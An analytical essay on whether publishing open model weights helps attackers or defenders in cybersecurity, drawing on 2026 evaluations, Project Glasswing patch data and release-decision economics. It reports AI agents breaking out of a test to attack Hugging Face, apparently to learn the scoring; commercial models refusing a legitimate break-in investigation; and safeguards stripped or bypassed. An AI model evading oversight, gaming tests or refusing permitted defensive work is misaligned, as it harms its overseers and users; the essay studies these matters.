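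Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to decide whether open models are more dangerous. Tests can measure how much a model helps a novice make a virus, but not how quickly a country would notice an outbreak and respond to it, which matters just as much to the balance between attack and defence. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. That accusation is a reason to have someone else run the tests, but it doesn't affect how long it takes to make vaccines.

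### Single points of failure and small defenders

The letter's signatories argue that if defence depends on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure. A theft, a technical fault or a government order could leave every hospital and power company that relied on that model without it, perhaps during an attack. This is a strong reason to keep capable open models available as a backup, but a weaker reason to publish the most powerful model as soon as it is ready, because a somewhat less capable backup can still be useful.

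The other good answer is that vetted programmes leave some defenders out. A company that gives selected defenders early access to a powerful model has to decide whom to trust, and large banks and government agencies are easier to check than strangers. Such a company might easily have overlooked Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils without pay. Zuckerberg argues that giving people cybersecurity capabilities is how society will secure "the long tail of systems" that no large institution looks after. Poorer countries have a similar problem. Chaudhry, who is originally from Pakistan, told TIME that AI-powered cyberattacks are much more dangerous to countries with new institutions and few resources.

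How much access helps depends on who gets it. A volunteer who maintains a program used by thousands of companies can fix a flaw for all of them, although the companies still have to install the fix. A firm that ignores updates gains almost nothing from a model that finds more flaws. A good programme for small defenders would therefore begin with the maintainers of shared software. Open weights are one way to reach maintainers whom nobody has thought to invite, but they also reach every small attacker.

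Some optimists appeal to history. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, citing a graph in which death rates from conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure that balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against, but fear of retaliation can stop countries from using them, so few deaths need not mean that defence is strong. A terrorist whom nobody can identify has less reason to fear retaliation.

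### Preparing before a capability spreads

The policy researcher Helen Toner takes a position between these two camps. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread whatever governments do, and that society should use the time before then to prepare. This adaptation window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", runs from a capability's first appearance in a closed model until anyone can get it.

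Pilz and colleagues had explained why capabilities spread even if nobody publishes weights. In a simplified version of their notation, the performance that a developer gets at time *t* from spending an amount *i* on computing is

*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*)

Chips and training methods improve, so *f* rises over time. As it rises, a given performance costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A new capability therefore appears first at the companies that spend the most, then comes within reach of smaller firms and finally of individuals.

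Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders usually have better models by then, which they can use to find flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. This supports part of Zuckerberg's claim, but the advantage depends on unequal access, because defenders need better models than attackers have. The advantage also shrinks if further improvements to models make little practical difference. Defenders may also need legal permission, for example to let an AI system act inside a power company's network.

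According to Toner, a government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can watch a small number of enormous computing centres. But to keep one fixed ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has already been difficult, requiring inspections, treaties and sometimes military force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that this was possible at all because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until governments had to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land.

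Toner's alternative is to make attacks less damaging. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

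Society can lengthen the window with better forecasts, which let people start preparing sooner, and modest delays to open release, which give them longer to finish. Toner sees value in the usual practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open ones catch up months or years later. Zuckerberg's proposal to share checkpoints with the government would also use this time, but he wants to avoid slowing public release and warns that America could lose its lead with even a month's delay.

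Pilz and colleagues would give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, because publishing them spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. A developer that publishes early leaves everyone less time to prepare before the capability spreads.

Toner acknowledges that her plan might not work. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or infrastructure companies might change too slowly. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to adapt. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

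The delay between closed and open models helps defenders only if they can prepare within it. In late 2026, open models are a few months behind closed ones, which gives a software company time to find and fix many flaws but is too short for anyone to develop a new vaccine and build the factories for it. Preparation for biological attacks would have to begin well before any model has the dangerous ability, on the basis of a forecast. Toner thought in 2025 that the time to begin had already come for known pathogens, after OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

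## What happened in cybersecurity in 2026

In 2026 defenders got an adaptation window of the kind Toner describes. In April, Anthropic held back a model because it was so good at hacking, and gave only selected defenders access to it. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that did almost as well on one test of hacking.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. The company said it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that lets an intruder take advantage of a flaw in a program. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies and open-source organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The Linux Foundation was one partner, and its head, Zemlin (2026), warned in *Introducing Project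 Glasswing* that the new models could often combine several flaws into a more serious attack.

On May 22, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The slow part of securing software was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic's public dashboard showed that the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches.

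Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Anthropic said the number was low because the 90 days its policy gives maintainers had not yet passed, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Schneier found "something fishy about the data", objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

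By September 8, the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May. That day, less than two weeks after the comparable Chinese model became available to download, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Even if all 202 were among the 1,596, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight.

The public record shows about 200 repairs before a comparable open model arrived. The true number is higher, because the ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, and that outsiders can't measure that part of the programme. Those patches may well make up most of the programme's repairs.

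Discovery continued to outpace repair in the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had grown to 37,966 findings by early November, nearly 12,000 more than in September, but with only 15 more fixes. On November 30, Anthropic gave a better figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two counts probably cover different things, because maintainers had been patching far too slowly to close that gap in a few weeks. Most of the flaws were still open by either count.

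Human review had become a bottleneck both for those finding flaws and for the maintainers receiving their reports. By October 8, Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers then have to check each report again, and they sometimes disagree with it. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real, but the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. These assessments can both be correct because a real bug isn't always a security risk.

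Repairs went faster where one organisation controlled the code. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though many of these may have been minor. Anthropic has far more money and computing power than a volunteer does, and it didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company to accept its fixes.

This complicates the balance-of-power claim. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, many more people could have searched for flaws, but the same maintainers would have had to deal with the flaws those people found. Wider access would have sped up repairs only if the new users had also written and tested patches that maintainers were willing to accept.

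### How far behind the open models were

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. To measure how much time defenders had, it matched each one with a closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, cryptography and working out how a finished program functions. Eighteen needed only a technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in security, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five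 months older.

In the second test, each model had to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and passes through about 20 machines, and the researchers estimate it would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

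UK AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months. It had been six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and because a model that stalls may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan. The networks also had nobody defending them. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

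The more serious limitation is that the closed models in these comparisons dated from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen. Its researchers cautioned that they couldn't predict from their results whether open models would make the same jumps.

Open models were also cheaper to use. One attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Security researchers were already worried about this in June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking more affordable. Low prices help attackers by letting them afford many failed attempts, but they also help maintainers who have no budget.

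The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a federal standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 separately by running the downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The stronger closed models were well ahead on at least one of CAISI's two main tests, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on both:

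| Model | Building exploits | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

In the first test, each model received 41 real flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, along with the official fix for each, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. The score is the share of milestones the model reached, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI turned off the filters around the closed models for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

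CAISI also combines the results of many tests into a single scale, on which a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 200 points ahead has odds of about 3 to 1, or a 76% chance, and a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. The scale lets CAISI compare models that have taken different tests, although the result is less certain for a model that has taken only one.

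GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated criminal purpose. CAISI adds that anyone running the weights can remove the refusals, so a malicious user could get at least as much help as the tests showed.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two institutes ran jointly before Moonshot published the model's weights. K3 scored 32% at building exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

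K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. Many real company networks are small and weakly defended, and the institutes concluded that K3 could attack such a network on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

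### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills. The agents were unreleased, and the attack did not involve open weights. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had been talking to one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

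Boudier said Hugging Face's staff used open models for their investigation when commercial ones didn't work. Reportedly, the commercial models refused to help and the model that replaced them was Chinese.

Somebody investigating a break-in needs a model to read the intruder's code, explain what it does and work out where the intruder went next. An attacker might send the same code with the same questions. A filter that sees only the text can't distinguish between them, and a strict filter will block both. An honest company can usually resolve this by proving who it is, but not while intruders are inside its systems.

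The episode is the best evidence from 2026 that defenders need models that nobody can withhold from them. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most powerful models. GLM-5.3 was not out yet, so whichever open model the staff used was probably well behind the best closed ones, but it was still useful. Advance approval to use a closed model without the strictest filters would also have met the need. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch to an open model because running them is its business. A hospital that got the same refusal would probably not have had an open model ready or staff who knew how to run one.

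### GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released the weights after a two-week delay. The model has 320 billion weights, fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and its licence permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai's model description, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from later training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of building exploits, and Z.ai wrote that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". But some of the gain was deliberate, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so another well-funded group might have been able to train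 GLM-5.2 in a similar way. CAISI's July scores for GLM-5.2 were therefore a poor guide to what people might soon be able to make from it.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as good news for defenders. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai ran the model on real software, found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity. The flaws were in operating systems, browsers and network software, and some had been there for about 40 years. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan a project's code. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reposted WIRED report, suggests that the model could greatly help companies that want a cheaper way to find weaknesses.

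These flaws are worth finding, and Z.ai found them without an invitation to Glasswing. But its figures are for flaws discovered and don't show how many have been repaired. Each report goes to a maintainer who may already have a backlog of reports from Anthropic, and some will describe the same flaws. By November, Anthropic's ledger contained 1,654 duplicates.

Maintainers gain more when they do the scanning themselves. They can check new code before publishing it, deal with the results at their own pace, and keep them private until they have a fix. Anyone with suitable hardware can use GLM-5.3 this way. In October, Anthropic offered a similar free service, OSS Scanner, which regularly checks open-source projects with Anthropic's strongest models if the maintainers sign up. This is probably easier for most volunteers because they don't need the hardware. However, Anthropic can withdraw the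 service, while maintainers who have downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it.

### GLM-5.3 as a tool for attackers

On September 29, Anthropic published a study of the same model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits much as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that it produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts in a test on browser flaws, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

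Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If each model made 410 independent attempts, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size, so the test gives no good reason to think that either model was better. The test covered only attacks on browsers, and the models may differ more on other targets or tasks.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests using simple methods, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. This weakness matters most when people use GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, for instance through a hosting company, because somebody who runs the weights at home and can remove the refusals has little need for these methods.

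Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in these results. Its opponents have interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts the company's position with that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. But reporting that a free rival had caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months does little to promote Anthropic's own products.

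Other testers support much of the study. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, published its own assessment on September 17 and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a compatible result. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which agrees with Z.ai's own claim. CAISI had also found in earlier tests that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and K3 permitted exploit-building, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding about weak safeguards.

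The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 harder scenarios based on real incidents, in which an attacker has to plan several dependent steps and recover from mistakes (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. UK AISI had likewise found that open models were further behind in long attacks than in short tasks. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been close to Mythos Preview at writing an exploit but much further behind at carrying out a whole attack.

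Irregular also found a reason to distrust high scores on bug-finding tests. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. Memory of the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it helps less with a flaw that has always been there. Closed models also drew on memorized code, so the scores of both open and closed models are less reliable. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code after the researchers told it not to, which matters to any security team that plans to let the model act freely in its own network.

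### The autumn attacks

In September, attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a system where companies store their code, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Speed alone doesn't show that they used an AI model, because attacks on the Heartbleed flaw also began within a day of its disclosure in 2014.

The most serious case of the year was in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites depend on. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups using OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in it. An attacker could take control of an unpatched site's server. One of the flaws was 14 years old, and somebody had noticed it in 2024 without realising how serious it was.

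PHP's maintainers planned to release a fix for a security flaw on October 21. Dan Lorenc, whose company was helping to test the fix, at first heard only that a problem was coming. That same night, his team found the flaw independently by giving a leading AI model a very basic request. If one group can find a flaw this easily, others probably can too. Amazon reported that attackers were using it by October 17, four days before the planned release. The news got out more than six hours early, and Lorenc's company shipped its fixed version ahead of schedule. Many websites, including DeviantArt and explain xkcd, went offline while they waited for a fix.

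Lorenc's quick rediscovery suggests that people using strong models tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But the defender has to fix the flaws before attackers find them, and in October some attackers found them first.

Some of the attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes intruders linked to China who attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the US government. It doesn't connect the intrusions with any AI model.

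The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, was offline only briefly when it was attacked. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff isolated the problem soon after the attacks began, used Claude to write fixes for the Archive's older versions of PHP, and tested the fixes by having models on their own machines carry out simulated attacks. Local models thus helped a small defender repair its systems quickly. Unlike in Hugging Face's case, the closed model did not refuse, perhaps because writing a fix looks less suspicious than analysing an attack. Staff used the local models for the simulated attacks, the part of the work that a commercial filter would be most likely to block.

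### Signs of harm and signs of benefit

At the end of October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited a claim Lambert had made a few weeks earlier. He had written that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little evidence that much had changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Others had predicted much worse, including a podcast host who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

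After what some people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He stressed he isn't a security expert, and he conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies look after software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit.

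Lambert's observation is evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, which implied that harm would be obvious soon after such a model spread, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that open models are making ordinary crime easier. A company that runs a closed model can find misuse in its logs and publish a report, but Z.ai can't see what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own computers, and the victim usually sees only the finished attack. Public reports will therefore tend to undercount attacks that used open models. Blanco wrote that by October 6 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which could mean that there had been none or that nobody could tell which model the attackers had used.

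Criminals also take time to adopt new tools. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months by early December.

The benefits are just as hard to measure. Hugging Face and the Internet Archive are good examples, but neither shows that defenders in general were patching faster because of open models. Anthropic's ledger can't show it either, since it lists flaws found with closed models. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have used only two. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or most of them may never have been much use to an attacker. VulnCheck leans towards the second explanation and calls the findings underwhelming.

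A fair test of the balance-of-power claim would compare repair times at similar software projects with and without a strong open model, while attackers have the same model. Nobody ran that test in 2026. The number of known flaws grew much faster than the number of people available to fix them. One Lawfare column argues that governments should prepare for everybody to have a model like Mythos on their desk, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Even if that is right, the maintainers of curl and PHP would need more help with repairs than they got in 2026.

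## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer with a strong new model has to decide whether to publish its weights without knowing how attackers and defenders will use it. Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer also has to consider what it might learn by waiting.

### The value of waiting

Economists studied such decisions long before AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Planners can postpone flooding a valley for a reservoir, but they can't fully restore the valley once they flood it. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more, but compares only the expected costs and benefits of building now, will be too ready to build. The comparison leaves out option value, the value of still having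 a choice after learning more.

The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open release would bring a benefit of 6 in each of two periods, and that there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it at any time causes a loss of 100. Releasing it now is worth

6 + 6 − 0.1 × 100 = 2

That is more than zero, so a developer that asked only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm would publish. But suppose it waits one period and testing shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer gives up the first 6 and publishes only if the model turns out to be safe, which has a 90% chance:

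0.9 × 6 = 5.4

Waiting is better, even though it loses half the benefit. But if the developer can learn nothing without releasing the model, releasing it in the second period is worth 6 − 10 = −4. A developer who waited would then never release it, so waiting is worth 0 and releasing now is better.

The decision therefore depends on where information about danger comes from. If only the public can find out whether a model is dangerous, the developer learns nothing by holding it back, and the many-eyes claim becomes an argument for releasing at once. But the public's findings come too late to prevent the loss of 100 and can only improve decisions about later models. The example leaves out this benefit, which may be large.

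Testers with full access to a model before release can learn a good deal by fine-tuning it as an attacker would and searching its training data. They are less likely to notice a fault as rare as the one in Alibaba's Qwen, or to foresee how criminals will use the model.

Imperfect testing can also be worthwhile. If a test detects a dangerous model with probability *q* and never flags a safe one, waiting is worth 5.4 − 9.4 × (1 − *q*), where 9.4 is the 10% chance of danger times the net loss of 94. Waiting is better than releasing now if the test detects more than about 64% of dangerous models.

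A developer can also collect evidence while people use the model, by offering it through an API first. Suppose that this brings half the usual benefit in the first period, and that a dangerous model causes a loss of 10 before the developer notices and shuts it off. If the developer publishes the weights of a safe model in the second period, the plan is worth

3 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4

Staged release widens access in steps, for example from vetted testers to an API to published weights, so that developers can look for dangers before taking the step they cannot undo. It assumes that misuse through the API would reveal those dangers, but attackers who expect to get the weights soon might wait for them.

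Irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting. If the loss were 20 instead of 100, releasing now would be worth 10, while waiting would still be worth only 5.4. Supporters of open weights can object that the effects of waiting may be hard to reverse too. If a few companies use the delay to make users dependent on their closed models, publishing the weights later may not restore competition.

### Harm compared with what?

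The loss counted against a release should include only the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst first identifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add and assesses how easily society could defend against it. The analysis should also state its uncertainties and assumptions.

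Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of its steps. Showing that a model can write a fraudulent email, for example, doesn't establish how many more frauds will succeed because of the model. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research at the time couldn't establish how much risk open models added.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also judged open weights by their marginal risk in its July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

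Both publications were right to ask for a comparison, but if the baseline rises with each release, the total harm can keep growing. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises a particular danger by no more than 10% over what is already public. Ten successive releases could each comply and together raise the danger to 2.6 times its original level, and 20 could raise it to almost seven times that level.

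Developers could keep the baseline fixed, such as at what people could do before open-weight models existed, or set an absolute limit that no open model may pass. Either would stop the gradual increase, but only if all developers followed it. A company that stopped at the limit while its rivals went past it would lose the benefits of release without protecting anyone. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a single company that can't influence the others, but a poor basis for a rule that covers them all.

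### Testing for the worst case

Developers have often estimated the risk of an open release by measuring how often the model refuses dangerous requests, which only shows how it behaves before anyone removes its safeguards. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assessed how dangerous a capable attacker could make it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played the part of an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained two versions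 to be as good as possible at a single field, one at biology, with a web browser to help it, and the other at hacking.

The researchers compared these versions with other companies' open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the company's term for a model that would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

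Training the hacking version on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference to its performance. Neither this version nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the hacking version's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or abandoning promising ideas, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little, but not much, to what open models could do in biology, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they had not trained the rival open models in the same way. But they also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and a more inventive attacker might have got further. They warned that developers should look at absolute as well as marginal risk, in case a series of small advances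 reaches a dangerous level.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. Six were urgent, and METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them and part of the sixth. For example, OpenAI added training data in response that more closely resembled one of the most important biology tests.

The unfinished item was a request for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI's case for release was that even the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, and that o3 was below "High". Outsiders could read the evidence for the first claim, but they couldn't check the second because OpenAI had not published the scores that would classify a model as "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them.

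METR's review also had limits. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise, and METR needed the company's approval to publish its findings, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or the possibility of a biology start-up doing extensive further training for honest reasons and then publishing a more dangerous model.

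Even so, a worst-case test is far more informative than a refusal rate. Its main weakness is that the result goes out of date as soon as better training methods appear, while the weights stay in use. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 much better at hacking in two months through further training alone.

### Two decisions in the summer of 2026

Thinking Machines, the company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company planned to publish a smaller model, Inkling-Small, once it had finished testing. Both were out by July 31, when Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how the company makes release decisions.

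The company asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. If a model is too risky to publish, the company can still offer it through a monitored API, allow fine-tuning on its own machines, or give access to vetted defenders. At each step, it aims to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". It says that a model it holds back today may become safe to publish as defences improve. This approach resembles the staged plan in the numerical example, because the company learns about the model while it can still withdraw it.

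Thinking Machines tested the Inkling models in three ways. Its own staff tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to use it, their responses to harmful requests, and their handling of text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable people, such as users at risk of suicide.
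- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Finally, a fine-tuning study tested the worst that the models could do. In the in-house tests, the models did about as well as other open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It had also considered whether Inkling was so easy to adapt that harmful abilities would become easier to use, a risk that comparing test scores would miss.

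This work was thorough, but the case was fairly easy because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company could therefore base its decision mostly on marginal risk. For a stronger model, it would have to judge whether defenders were ready. One possible measure of readiness in cybersecurity is the share of known serious flaws that maintainers have fixed, and by that measure defenders were not ready in the autumn of 2026.

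Z.ai faced a harder decision two weeks later, because GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The company announced the model on August 14 but held back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were released, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

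The delay shows that a company can stage the release of a model it intends to publish, even in a competitive market. The public probably lost little by waiting, because the previous model, GLM-5.2, was already available. Hugging Face had used it to investigate the July break-in.

But two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days that Anthropic gives maintainers to fix a reported flaw, and most organisations could not have repaired much before the weights came out. The extra work did not make the safeguards strong either, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple methods in most of their tests.

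Z.ai had also announced the release date in advance. A delay has option value only if the developer is prepared to change its mind. If Z.ai would have published regardless of what its partners found, the two weeks only gave defenders a short head start.

### Meta's releases in 2026

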